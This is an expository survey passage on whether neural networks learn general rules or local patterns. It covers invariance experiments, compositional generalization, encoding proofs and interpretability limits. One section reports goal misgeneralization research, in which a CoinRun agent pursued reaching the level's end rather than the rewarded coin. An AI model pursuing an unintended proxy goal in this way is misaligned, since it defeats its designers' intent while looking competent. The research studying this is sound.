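When one quarter of the canvas was empty during training, the network still recognized some letters there. When the training data included T to Z in that quarter, the network no longer recognized A to S there, although those letters had appeared in the same places as before. Training data that supports a competing rule can therefore harm generalization more than missing data does.

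### Losing invariance through further training

A network can also learn invariance to position and then lose it. Biscione and Bowers trained networks on three-dimensional objects placed all over the canvas until the networks got at least 95% right. They then continued training with the same objects only at the left edge. Accuracy stayed high there but fell to 79.56% across the canvas. The networks seemed to have learned to ignore the areas that were now always empty.

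Biscione and Bowers attribute the loss to *catastrophic interference*, in which training on a new task overwrites weights that an earlier task relied on. To check, they needed a measure of invariance that did not require retraining, so they compared the activity inside the network when the same item appeared in two places. Let *T* be the average similarity between two views of the same item in different places, and *U* the average similarity between different items in those places. Their measure is

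*I* = (*T* − *U*) / (1 − *U*)

If *T* is 0.9 and *U* is 0.5, *I* is 0.8. If both are 0.9, *I* is 0, because the network's responses to different items are as similar as its responses to shifted copies of one item. Subtracting *U* prevents a network from scoring high only because it responds to everything in the same way.

In nearly all cases, *I* was below 0.2 before any training. After the networks were trained on one set of items placed all over the canvas, it averaged 0.83 on the other sets, which they had never seen. It fell again after retraining at one location. The accuracy scores after retraining may therefore understate what the networks had learned before. More generally, a test on frozen weights measures only what the model retains after its last stage of training, so a failure does not prove that the model never learned the regularity.

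Biscione and Bowers (2021) extended the work in *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training* to six changes: position, rotation, size, brightness, contrast and viewpoint. One of their networks learned to judge whether two pictures showed the same object, a task on which guessing would give 50% accuracy. They trained a separate copy for each kind of change on ten classes, such as benches and bottles, then tested it without retraining on ten others, such as airplanes and guitars. Accuracy was above 90% for every change except viewpoint. Several standard classifiers also developed strong invariance to the changes, even when trained on as few as 50 objects from ten classes.

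### Turning solid objects

A new viewpoint may be harder for a network than a new position, because turning a solid object hides some parts and reveals others, which shifting its picture does not do. *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (Cooper, Harari and colleagues, 2025) examines which new orientations a network can generalize to.

Cooper and colleagues used 50 objects of one kind, such as 50 airplane models, and trained the network to name the individual object, so guessing would be right 2% of the time. During training, some objects appeared at every orientation. The others appeared only in a narrow range, for example with the nose pointing down. These restricted objects could spin freely about one axis, but their other two angles stayed within about 14 degrees of a fixed value. They varied the number of fully shown objects from 10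 to 40 and kept the total at 200,000 images, or 4,000 per object. They always tested the network on ten restricted objects, at orientations in which it had not seen them.

Accuracy on the new orientations rose with the number of fully shown objects. The number of images stayed the same, so the gain came from variety. But it was almost entirely limited to *flat rotations*, the kind you get by turning a photograph on a table. The networks always scored well above chance at those orientations, but at or below 2% at the rest. The pattern was similar for cars and for abstract figures built from blocks, and it held for both convolutional networks and transformers.

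An earlier version of the work, *To Which Out-Of-Distribution Object Orientations Are DNNs Capable of Generalizing?* (2021), describes the pattern mathematically. Any orientation can be reached from any other by a single turn through an angle *φ* about some axis *e*. For each test orientation, the researchers computed two scores by comparing it with all the training orientations of the restricted objects:

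- closeness: the largest value of 1 − *φ*/π, which is 1 for an orientation in the training set and 0 for one that is half a turn away
- flatness: the largest value of |*c* · *e*|, where *c* is the direction of the camera, which is 1 when the axis points straight along the line of sight

When training included few fully shown objects, closeness predicted the networks' accuracy better than flatness did, as one would expect if they had learned a local pattern. As the number of those objects grew, closeness became a worse predictor and flatness a better one. With enough variety, the networks could recognize an airplane after a large flat rotation they had never seen it undergo.

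Cooper and colleagues propose that this ability spreads through shared features. Many neurons in a network each respond to a particular feature, perhaps the shape of a wing. Fully shown objects train such a neuron to respond to its feature at many orientations. If a restricted airplane has the same feature, the neuron responds to it at those orientations too, without extra training. In support, they found that the network's invariance for restricted objects closely matched its invariance for fully shown ones, and that more invariant networks were more accurate. These are correlations, and the networks were fairly small, so the explanation is plausible but not proven.

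This view also leaves the other rotations unexplained. The networks saw up to 40 airplanes from every side, so the training data demonstrated those rotations many times, but more demonstrations did not help with the restricted airplanes. The 2021 version suggests that the task might be impossible, even for people, because the restricted views may not contain enough information. The 2025 version attributes the failure to the learning process, because the networks could tell all the objects apart at all the orientations they had trained on. That argument is weak because a network may easily recognize an airplane's tail after seeing it, yet have no way to work out what the tail looks like from views of the nose. Testing people on the same pictures would help decide between the two explanations.

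ImageNet training had helped a lot with shifts, but it did not help with rotations. In the 2021 experiments, networks pretrained on ImageNet were less accurate than networks trained from scratch. One possible reason is that random cropping moves the objects in photographs but doesn't turn them.

### How many combinations training needs

In *When and how convolutional neural networks generalize to out-of-distribution category–viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of variety more directly. They tested networks on combinations of category and viewpoint missing from the training data. For example, a network that had seen a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side would have to recognize a Thunderbird from the side and also report that it was a side view.

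Madan and colleagues arranged each of their data sets as a grid, with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint. In the simplest, the rows were the digits 0 to 8 and the columns were nine positions in the image, giving 81 combinations. Another had five car models and five ranges of viewing angle, giving 25. They set aside one cell in every row and column for testing, and trained networks on increasing shares of the remaining cells. The number of training images again stayed fixed. In the car experiments it was 3,400, so a network trained on 10 combinations got about 340 images of each, while one trained on 20 got about 170.

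As the networks trained on more combinations, they did better on unseen combinations and slightly worse on new images of the seen ones. Madan and colleagues found no minimum number of combinations at which generalization begins. Their main score, which combines accuracy on category and viewpoint, rose steadily, although the two accuracies did not always rise individually.

The inside of the networks changed along with the scores. For each neuron that favored a category, Madan and colleagues calculated a *selectivity* score,

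*S* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

where *a* is its average response to that category and *b* its average response to the others. They also calculated an *invariance* score, which is 1 minus the difference between its strongest and weakest responses to the favored category across viewpoints. A neuron that responds to Thunderbirds at 0.8 to 1.0 from every angle, averaging 0.9, and to other cars at 0.1 on average, scores 0.8 on both. Neurons scored higher on the two measures combined when training included more combinations. Madan and colleagues note that this evidence, too, is correlational.

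Besides the variety of the training data, the network's design affected how well it handled unseen combinations. Two separate networks, one for category and one for viewpoint, did far better on these combinations than a single network that learned both tasks from the same images, even when the separate networks had an eighth as many neurons. A network that reports viewpoint has to keep information about it, which may make it harder to ignore viewpoint when identifying the category. When Madan and colleagues removed the final pooling step in the digit experiments, the network's accuracy at identifying digits in unseen combinations fell to the baseline. Gaps in the data alone did not cause these failures, because a different network succeeded with the same gaps.

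More recent work supports the emphasis on variety. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the amount of data and its diversity separately, and found that diversity drives generalization to new combinations. When training covered more combinations, the networks came to represent each one as a sum of parts. If the representation of a car is a "model" part plus a "viewpoint" part, then

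Thunderbird from the side = Thunderbird from the front + Lancer from the side − Lancer from the front

and three combinations are enough to work out the fourth. Uselis and colleagues proved that this structure allows perfect generalization from few combinations. DINO and CLIP, two widely used image models that had already trained on large collections, did better than chance on new combinations but far from perfectly, which suggests that they have the structure only in part.

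### The reply that coverage is not a rule

Supporters of the local-pattern view can reply that a learner which needs to see every shift has learned only the cases it was shown, not a rule. A network with built-in invariance doesn't need those examples. As *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) points out, if *f*(*gx*) = *f*(*x*) for every shift *g*, then a network that classifies *x* correctly will also classify *gx* correctly, so seeing *gx* as well adds nothing. A network that improves only when its training data include more shifts may just be filling in a larger region of inputs.

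The experiment with the upper-right quarter best supports this reply. In one version, A to Y appeared all over the canvas and only Z stayed in the quarter. The network had 25 examples of letters whose position did not matter, yet it never recognized a Z outside the quarter. A theory that models networks as *kernels*, or measures of similarity between inputs, addresses when such a symmetry carries over from some classes to others. The reply also fits the results in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, where the classifier's accuracy dropped sharply outside the range of shifts it had trained on.

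The training data partly excuse the failure with Z. Every example outside the quarter was some other letter, so training discouraged the answer "Z" there. By contrast, the network that learned digits at the left edge saw no examples elsewhere while it was learning them, so nothing discouraged it from recognizing digits in other places. But the shape of a Z was enough to identify it anywhere, and a learner that used shape alone would have had no reason to treat other letters as evidence about Z. Dasgupta and colleagues' image classifiers made a similar mistake when photographs of blond women made them worse at recognizing blond men as men.

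Other results count against the reply, at least in its simplest form. If the networks had learned only a list of objects and the positions where each had appeared, the VGG16 network could not have recognized 96.8% of digits across the canvas after seeing them in one place, and Cooper and colleagues' networks could not have recognized restricted airplanes after large flat rotations. In both cases, the networks had seen other objects transformed during training and could then recognize objects they had never seen transformed that way.

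Invariance learned in this way is usually less exact than built-in invariance. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) reports that small networks trained on transformed copies of handwritten digits came closer to invariance with more training images, and that invariance was harder to learn in networks with more weights. A small training set can therefore cause a failure even if it covers all the transformations.

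The reply is stronger for positions that no object occupied during training. A rule has to hold throughout a stated domain, so whether the network learned one depends on the domain the tester chooses. If the domain is every position where the network has seen letters move freely, its score of 96.8% on digits comes close to what a rule would produce. If the domain also includes the quarter of the canvas that Biscione and Bowers left empty, the network falls short on most letters. It did recognize E and Z everywhere, but Biscione and Bowers could not explain why.

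## The view that scores alone cannot show what was learned

Supporters of the first two views infer a cause from a test score. Skeptics object that very different procedures can produce the same score, so passing or failing a test doesn't show what a model learned. They also want evidence from inside the network.

### Many rules fit the same examples

A finite set of examples rarely singles out one rule. Researchers at Bell Labs tested whether layered networks could learn a concept from a fraction of its possible examples. *Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Network* (1988) calls this task ill-defined, because many concepts generally fit the same training set. A companion paper, *Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* (1988), describes learning as a step-by-step reduction of *entropy*, a measure of roughly how many different mappings the network could still end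 up with. Restricting each intermediate unit to part of the input lowered the entropy of the design, and the trained networks generalized better.

Restricting what a network can compute rules out most ways of labeling the eight-cell strip, but it still leaves several that fit the training data. The six training pairs leave 22 pairs unlabeled, which is 22 bits of entropy if every way of labeling them is equally likely. Suppose the network's design makes its output depend only on the gap between the two black cells. The gap can be anything from 1 to 7, so only 2⁷ mappings from gap to label are possible. The training pairs fix the labels for gaps of 1, 2 and 3, which leaves 16 mappings, or four bits.

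Shifting or reversing the strip does not change the gap, so all 16 mappings score 100% on every shift and reversal of the training pairs. One is the intended rule, but another outputs "touching" when the gap is 1 or 5, so it wrongly labels the pair (1,6) as touching. A perfect score on these tests therefore doesn't establish that a network learned the rule, even if the network ignores position completely.

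Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, raised a different problem. Hinton (1989), in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, observed that researchers often judged a network to have generalized correctly when its answers agreed with their own, which did not help them predict when a network would succeed. Hinton then argued that correct generalization, however one defines it, must depend on the *encoding*, the way a developer turns inputs and outputs into numbers. Put one fixed mapping *M*ᵢ in front of a network *f* and another, *M*ₒ, behind it. The whole system now computes

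*M*ₒ(*f*(*M*ᵢ(*x*)))

By choosing the two mappings, a developer can turn a network that generalizes in one way into a system that generalizes in any other way.

The template learner from the strip had stored only the touching pairs in cells 1 to 4. Suppose *M*ᵢ subtracts four from both cell numbers whenever both are above 4. The training pairs don't change, so training goes exactly as before. But (5,6) now reaches the network as (1,2), and the template learner's score on the four-cell shift rises from 50% to 100%. If a different *M*ᵢ swaps each touching pair in cells 5 to 8 with a separated one, the rule learner's score on the same test falls from 100% to zero, although nothing inside the learner has changed.

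Both of these mappings contain the answer, or its opposite, so most people would attribute the first success and the second failure to *M*ᵢ. Hinton's argument shows that a score depends on both the network and its encoding, and that a tester who sees only the score cannot tell how much each contributed. It does not imply that every encoding is equally reasonable.

### The coin at the end of the level

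The same ambiguity appears in agents trained to play games. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, so going to the coin and going right always earned the same reward.

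When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills but appears to pursue an unintended goal. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. The agent can miss the coin either way, so the share of coins it collects does not distinguish between the two kinds of failure.

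That share can also overstate what an agent learned. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent, trained with the coin always at the right, got it in 59.13% of the levels where its position was random. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50% of levels, so the standard agent's score is weak evidence that it partly learned the rule. An agent that ignores coins will still run into many of them by accident, and the difference between the two agents may be due only to the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

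Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of each level could handle coins placed anywhere in the level. These results favor the view that failure reveals gaps in the training data. However, when Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese within a region at the upper right corner of a maze game, the agents kept using location as a cue until that region was quite large.

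In another maze experiment, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then tested it in mazes containing a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time. The researchers had to decide whether this counted as a failure, because the training data was equally consistent with the goal of reaching lines and the goal of reaching yellow things.

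### A proof that two words must score the same

For some tasks, one can prove before any training that a network will fail. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2021), in *Invariance, encodings, and generalization*, consider a learner that rates two-letter words. The training set might label AA, GG, LL and MM as good, and AG, LM, GL and MA as bad. Most people would immediately call YY good and YZ bad, although neither Y nor Z appeared in the examples.

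Let *L*(*D*, *w*) be the rating that a learner gives to the word *w* after training on *D*. Let *t* be the operation that swaps Y and Z whenever one of them is the second letter of a word, and leaves every other word alone. It turns YY into YZ, so unlike the transformations in earlier tests it changes the right answer. Applying *t* to every training word, while keeping the labels, gives the training set *tD*. The proof needs two conditions:

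1. *tD* = *D*: the swap leaves the training set unchanged.
2. *L*(*tD*, *tw*) = *L*(*D*, *w*): swapping the letters in both the training set and the test word makes no difference to the rating.

The result follows in two steps, one for each condition:

*L*(*D*, *tw*) = *L*(*tD*, *tw*) = *L*(*D*, *w*)

Since no training word contains Y or Z, the first condition holds. If the second also holds, setting *w* to YY gives *L*(*D*, YZ) = *L*(*D*, YY). The learner then gives a good word and a bad word the same rating, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

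Whether the second condition holds depends on the encoding and the training method. The most common encoding is *one-hot*, which represents each letter by 26 numbers, with a 1 in that letter's place and 0 everywhere else. A word is then 52 numbers, and *t* exchanges the last two numbers. An ordinary network first multiplies these numbers by a table of weights. Exchanging two inputs has the same effect as exchanging the two matching columns of weights, and if the starting weights are random, the exchanged table was as likely as the original. Training then changes both versions in matching ways.

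The equality holds for the distribution of ratings over many training runs, because the starting weights are random. In a single run, YY may score above YZ by chance.

Brugiapaglia and colleagues proved the second condition for several training methods, some of which penalize large weights. The middle column of the table covers encodings whose letter codes are all at right angles to each other, like one-hot codes, but point in arbitrary directions. In an overlapping encoding, different letters share some of their active numbers.

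| Training method | One-hot encoding | Other codes at right angles | Overlapping codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the single best set of weights, with a penalty on their squares | Proved | Proved | Not covered |
| Finding the single best set of weights, with a penalty on their absolute sizes | Proved | Not covered | Not covered |
| Stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps on batches of examples | Proved | Proved | Not covered |
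| Adam, a popular variant that scales each weight's steps separately | Proved | Not covered | Not covered |

The proof's conclusion may not hold for a convolutional network, because it uses the same weights at many positions. Exchanging two of its inputs is therefore not the same as exchanging two sets of weights, so the argument for the second condition fails. The proof also assumes random starting weights, so it doesn't apply to a network whose earlier training included Y and Z.

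Adding the missing letters to the training data may not help. Suppose the training set also contained AY, AZ, BY, BZ and so on up to XY and XZ, all correctly labeled as bad. The swap *t* exchanges AY and AZ, and does the same for the other pairs, so the training set as a whole still doesn't change. The network has now seen both letters many times, but the proof still applies, so YY and YZ must get the same score. Biscione and Bowers's nine squares had a similar effect.

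### How another encoding escapes

Brugiapaglia and colleagues tested whether the proof describes practical networks. They trained networks on the 24 good words from AA to XX and 48 bad ones, then tested them on words containing Y and Z, repeating each experiment 40 times. With one-hot codes and with random codes at right angles, the ratings of the new words showed no sign of the rule. This held for ordinary networks with one, two or three hidden layers, and for recurrent networks trained with Adam.

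The third encoding gave each letter three active numbers out of 26, chosen at random, so Y and Z now shared some of their active numbers with letters in the training set. On average, the networks rated YY and ZZ above YZ and ZY, though their ratings were far from perfect. The earlier *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper, 2020) found the same pattern in ordinary networks trained with Adam. Networks given random codes at right angles to one another also failed there, although the table marks that case as not covered, so a network can fail without meeting the conditions that guarantee failure.

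An experiment with handwritten digits shows especially clearly how the encoding affects the score. One network read each image and output ten probabilities, one per digit, and a second network used two such outputs to judge whether a pair of images showed the same digit. The second network was trained on the digits 0 to 7 and then tested on 8s and 9s. It did better when the first network had trained for only one pass through its data than when the first network had trained for 12, the best number. A well-trained first network outputs nearly one-hot codes, while a poorly trained one spreads its probabilities over several digits, and the resulting overlap between codes raised the second network's score on the new digits.

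This result makes it hard to tell whether the network or the encoding is responsible for the failure. A supporter of the local-pattern view can fairly say that a network with one-hot inputs did not learn the rule. But the same design partly followed the rule with another encoding, so the failure depends on the encoding as well as the network. The partial success is equally unclear, because the network may be responding to similarities between codes that happen to favor YY. Brugiapaglia and colleagues leave the reader to decide whether this counts as learning the rule. They also show that overlapping codes don't remove the problem entirely. If the tester invents new "letters" whose codes are at right angles to everything in training, a matching pair and a non-matching pair must again score the same. Such inputs don't stand for any real letter, so a network's failure on them matters less.

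### A perfect score from a built-in bias

The proof concerns failures, and Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025) make the matching case about success in *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard*. They built two sets of puzzles, which they call worlds. Each puzzle is a 32-by-32 grid containing a black canvas with one red or blue object on it, plus a signal specifying which of two actions to perform. In the Translate world, the actions move the object in one of two directions. In the Rotate world, they turn it by 90 or 180 degrees. The network has to output the resulting picture, and an answer counts as correct only if every pixel is right.

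The object's shape, its color and the action can each take two values, which makes eight combinations. These can be drawn as the corners of a cube, with an edge between any two that differ in only one of the three. Training covered one corner and its three neighbors. New puzzles with these four combinations form the test set at distance 0. Of the remaining corners, three are one edge away from the nearest training combination and the last is two edges away. Size and position varied at random throughout.

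The researchers tested a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a transformer and two designs of their own, which use a *pointer* layer to build the output by copying pixels from the input. The first, APN, computes the row and column of each pixel's destination independently. The second, APLN, finds the whole column first and then the row within it, which biases it toward moving entire rows and columns together.

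In Translate, APLN got every picture right, even at distance 2. APN leveled off at around 80% and did slightly worse at distance 2 than at distance 1. The transformer reached about 40% at distance 1, and the other two networks reached no more than 10%. None of these three produced any correct pictures at distance 2. None of the five designs generalized properly when trained in Rotate, though APN and APLN solved some of the puzzles at distance 1.

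With the pointer layer, every output pixel could be traced to its source. In both worlds, APLN copied pixels in whole rows and columns, as its designers intended. It did not group the object's pixels and move them as a unit. In Rotate, it sometimes produced a correct answer by shuffling several rows and columns. APN copied larger patches with ragged edges that did not match the objects either. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis conclude that APLN's perfect score came from the bias they had built in, and that the network had not learned separate, reusable representations of objects and actions.

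That conclusion is right about the mechanism, but it doesn't show that APLN failed to learn the rule. With one object on a plain background, moving all the rows and columns moves the object correctly. APLN gave the right answer for every combination in the test, so it met the definition of a rule on that domain. A better test would show two objects and require only one to move, as in the *Compositional-ARC* grids where only L-shaped objects move. The Rotate scores come from separately trained copies, so they show the limits of the design, not what the Translate network had learned.

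The comparison between the two pointer networks is also uneven. To keep their overall sizes similar, the researchers gave APN a final processing layer of 32 units, compared with 256 for APLN, and this hurt APN's results. They tested only five designs and tried few training settings.

The wrong pictures were more informative than the scores, because a count of fully correct pictures doesn't show that the two networks failed in different ways. When the convolutional network was wrong at distance 1 in Translate, it usually drew the right object but moved it the way that kind of object had moved in training. When the transformer was wrong, it often moved the object correctly but left out or added a few pixels.

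### Hypotheses that tests can rule out

Defenders of behavioral testing can accept all of this and reply that tests don't need to prove a hypothesis in order to be useful. They can eliminate the alternatives one at a time. Langosco and colleagues did so with CoinRun. Their agent's behavior fitted both "move right" and "move to the wall", because the level ended in a wall. They therefore made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, which rules out the second hypothesis. (It might still have learned to move away from its starting point, which was always on the left. Starting it in the middle of a level would help to check.)

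How many alternative rules a tester can eliminate depends on the size of the domain. On the eight-cell strip, a tester can try all 28 pairs, and a learner that gets them all right has, by definition, learned the rule. The 16 mappings that passed every shift and reversal differ only on the ten pairs with gaps of 4 or more. When the domain is too large to test in full, the tester has to decide which alternatives are worth ruling out, and the skeptics' examples help with that.

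Elimination stops at procedures that always agree, like the template learner and the memorizer on the strip. Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025), in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, use a case in which both procedures are correct. One procedure doubles a number and then adds 2. Another adds 1 and then doubles the result. Since

2*x* + 2 = 2(*x* + 1)

no input can tell them apart. Whether this matters depends on the question. If "what the model learned" means the mapping, both procedures have learned the same thing and a complete set of scores would settle the matter. If it means the steps the model goes through, scores can never settle it.

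He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, turn this limit into a formula. Suppose a researcher wants to establish a claim about a network's mechanism, with a probability of at most *α* of asserting it wrongly. Let *D*\* be the average information per trial that separates the true mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false. A procedure that is sure to establish a true claim then needs, on average, at least

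ln(1/*α*) / *D*\*

trials. With *α* at 0.05 and *D*\* at 0.1, that is about 30. If the only trials allowed are ones on which the two mechanisms behave identically, *D*\* is zero and no number of trials is enough.

They built such a pair from a small recurrent network, in which signals loop back, and a chain that passes signals straight through. At a fixed delay after the input, their outputs are identical, so no number of input-output tests at that delay could distinguish them. Recording the activity of a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the right one after about 17 trials. Recording all four units gave the same odds after about four trials.

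### What inspection adds

He and colleagues also examined 30 recurrent networks that they had trained on examples to report whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find where a network kept the running answer, they replaced the activity of a few units with activity from a different sequence and checked whether the output changed to match. The smallest set of units that passed this check at least 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. Training data and accuracy therefore do not determine how a network arranges its computation, though all 30 networks may still follow the same rule despite their different wiring.

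*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes between identifying what a model represents and explaining how its components combine that information to produce behavior. For example, Morrison and colleagues trained 100 small networks on 2*x* + 2 and could perfectly recover the intermediate results 2*x* and *x* + 1 from every hidden layer. Each is a simple function of the input, so its presence did not show that the network used it. Comparing the networks' activity and weights also didn't reliably distinguish doubling *x* and then adding 2 from adding 1 and then doubling.

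They then measured how quickly each network learned new tasks, as a third kind of evidence. A network that computes 2*x* and then adds 2 needs only one change to compute 4*x* + 2, but two to compute 4*x* + 4. For a network that computes *x* + 1 and then doubles it, 4*x* + 4 is the easier of the two. Using six pairs of new tasks like these, the researchers classified 13 networks as following the first procedure and 54 as following the second, and left 33 unclassified. Random guessing would have put about 22 of the 100 into one group or the other. A network's performance on numbers far outside the training range did not predict its group.

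The method no longer tests a frozen model, and its result depends on how the model learns. Morrison and colleagues built a network by hand so that it plainly doubled its input and then added 2. With ordinary training, their method identified this procedure. When they added a penalty that pulled the network's weights toward each other, the method identified the other procedure, even though the starting weights were the same. Either the method is unreliable, or a network's procedure depends partly on how it would learn next.

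### Where inspection is itself uncertain

Inspecting a network's internals can be as ambiguous as scoring its outputs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR in several ways, such as by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for the input pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1).

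Méloux and colleagues found many parts of the network that each reproduced its behavior perfectly alone, and more than one valid interpretation of each part. They also started with two candidate procedures and looked for each in the network. Both passed a demanding check, in which the researchers changed the internal activity that supposedly stood for one of the procedure's steps, and the output always changed as it should if the network were following that procedure. The network seemed to be following two incompatible procedures at once. One response they discuss is to stop expecting a unique explanation and ask only whether an explanation predicts the network's behavior or helps people change it.

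To claim that a network follows a procedure, a researcher needs a mapping between the network's activity and the procedure's steps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any procedure can be matched perfectly to any network if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. In experiments, near-perfect matches appeared even in networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, so the matches came from the mapping.

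The usual remedy is to allow only simple, linear mappings. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had found a pretrained large language model that needed anything more complicated, though some small recurrent networks do. Linearity is therefore a reasonable assumption for many models, but a researcher who relies on it may miss a procedure that the network stores in another form.

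Attention patterns can also mislead, even when they look meaningful. They show how strongly a transformer draws on each position in its input, and they are popular because they are easy to read. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) describes transformers that copied sequences of brackets with more than 96% accuracy while their readable attention patterns gave a false picture of how they did it. Information could reach the output by routes the patterns did not show.

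In CoinRun, the network's internal values gave a misleading impression of what the agent was doing, which a behavioral test corrected. The agent had two parts, an *actor* that chose its moves and a *critic* that estimated how much reward to expect. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were highest when the agent was at the end wall and did not clearly change when a coin was visible. These estimates alone would suggest that the agent was trying to reach the wall, but the test with the permeable wall showed that the actor was doing something else. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, so there was no single answer to what "the agent" had learned.

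Evidence from inside a model may be more reliable for forecasting what the model will do than for explaining why. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained hundreds of transformers on simple tasks in which several rules fitted the training data perfectly. Using only attention patterns on familiar kinds of input, they successfully predicted which rule each model would follow on unfamiliar ones. However, when they disabled the parts of the network responsible for these patterns, they found that a pattern could suppress the rule it predicted. They also still had to test the models on unfamiliar inputs to find out whether their forecasts were right.

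## Whether a transformation seen on some classes carries over to others

Suppose a network sees some classes in every orientation during training and another class in only some. If it learns to ignore orientation, it should recognize that other class in the missing orientations too. The predictions of the local-pattern view and the training-data view differ most in this case. If networks learn only local patterns, examples of one class should do little to help them recognize another, but if failures come from gaps in the training data, examples of other classes might fill those gaps.

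### A digit that was never upright

Perin and Deny (2025), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested this with handwritten digits. They made *N* copies of every digit, rotated in equal steps through a full circle, so with *N* = 8 the copies were 45 degrees apart. They then withheld all the upright copies of one class, such as the 5s. They trained on a random 90% of the other images and used the remaining 10% as the original test set. The upright 5s were the transformed test set, although upright is the normal orientation. They repeated this for each of the ten digits.

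They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much like a language model processes words. With eight angles, each network was about as accurate on the original test set as on its training images, but considerably less accurate on the upright copies of the withheld digit. The paper plots these accuracies but doesn't give exact figures. Accuracy on the upright copies did not recover later when they trained for more than 1,000 passes through the data instead of the usual 20.

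The networks had trained on most of the rotated copies of the same handwritten 5s, including copies tilted 45 degrees to either side. Their training data also included the other nine digits, both tilted and upright.

Part of the drop may come from ambiguous digits, since a rotated 9 can look like a 6. *LieAugmenter* (2025) points out that a model that has learned rotation more accurately may confuse the two more often. Perin and Deny's averages include both digits, but these are only two of the ten classes, so they can account for at most 20 percentage points of the drop.

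Perin and Deny varied the number of angles from 2 to 64. Accuracy on the withheld pose rose with the number of angles, and the networks succeeded when there were enough. With 64 angles, the copies are less than 6 degrees apart, so the training data include 5s that are almost upright. A learner that relied on nearby examples would also improve as angles were added. The improvement was gradual, without a sudden jump that would suggest a network had discovered rotation.

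### Predicting from similarity

Perin and Deny explain these results with a theory based on kernels. A kernel *k*(*x*, *x*′) takes two inputs and returns a number for how similar they are. *Kernel regression* uses these similarities to predict the answer for a new input *x*:

prediction = *w*₁*k*(*x*, *x*₁) + *w*₂*k*(*x*, *x*₂) + …

The sum has one term for each training example. The method sets the weights *w* so that the formula gives the correct answer for every training example.

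Kernel regression matters here because training a network becomes equivalent to it as the number of units in each layer grows toward infinity, provided the starting weights are suitably scaled. The kernel, called the *neural tangent kernel*, depends on the network's design and stays fixed throughout training.

Take one example from class A, whose correct answer is +1, and one from class B, whose correct answer is −1. Rotate both through *N* equal steps and arrange the 2*N* images around a circle in alternating order: A₀, B₀, A₁, B₁ and so on. If the similarity of any two images depends only on how many places apart they are on this circle, the table of all their similarities is a *circulant matrix*. Each row is the row above moved one place to the right, with the last number wrapping around to the front.

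Such a table has one *eigenvalue*, λ, for each of 2*N* patterns of answers around the circle. The eigenvalue measures how strongly the kernel supports that pattern. One pattern gives every image the same answer, and the others change at different rates. The fastest alternates between +1 and −1 at every step, and its eigenvalue is λ*ɴ*. The correct answers follow this pattern because the classes alternate around the circle.

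In their Proposition 4, Perin and Deny prove that if one image is withheld from training, the size of the error on it is

*r* = (1/λ*ɴ*) / (the mean of 1/λ over all 2*N* patterns)

The prediction for the withheld image is its correct answer multiplied by 1 − *r*. When *r* is 0, the prediction is perfect. When *r* is between 0 and 1, the prediction is too small in magnitude but has the right sign, so a classifier that uses only the sign is still correct. When *r* is above 1, the prediction has the wrong sign, so the classifier misclassifies the image.

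### Four points on a circle

The smallest useful case has two classes in two orientations each, which gives the four images A₀, B₀, A₁ and B₁. A₀ is the withheld image. Each image has a similarity of 1 to itself, *a* to the other image of its own class, and *b* to each image of the other class. The first row of the similarity table is therefore (1, *b*, *a*, *b*), and *a* and *b* determine the table's eigenvalues.

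| Quantity | Formula | *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.2 | *a* = 0.35, *b* = 0.35 | *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue for equal answers | 1 + 2*b* + *a* | 1.9 | 2.05 | 2.2 |
| Eigenvalue for each of the two intermediate patterns | 1 − *a* | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Eigenvalue for alternating answers | 1 − 2*b* + *a* | 1.1 | 0.65 | 0.2 |
| Mean inverse eigenvalue | | 1.36 | 1.28 | 1.99 |
| Error, *r* | | 0.67 | 1.21 | 2.51 |
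| Prediction for A₀ (correct answer +1) | 1 − *r* | 0.33 | −0.21 | −1.51 |

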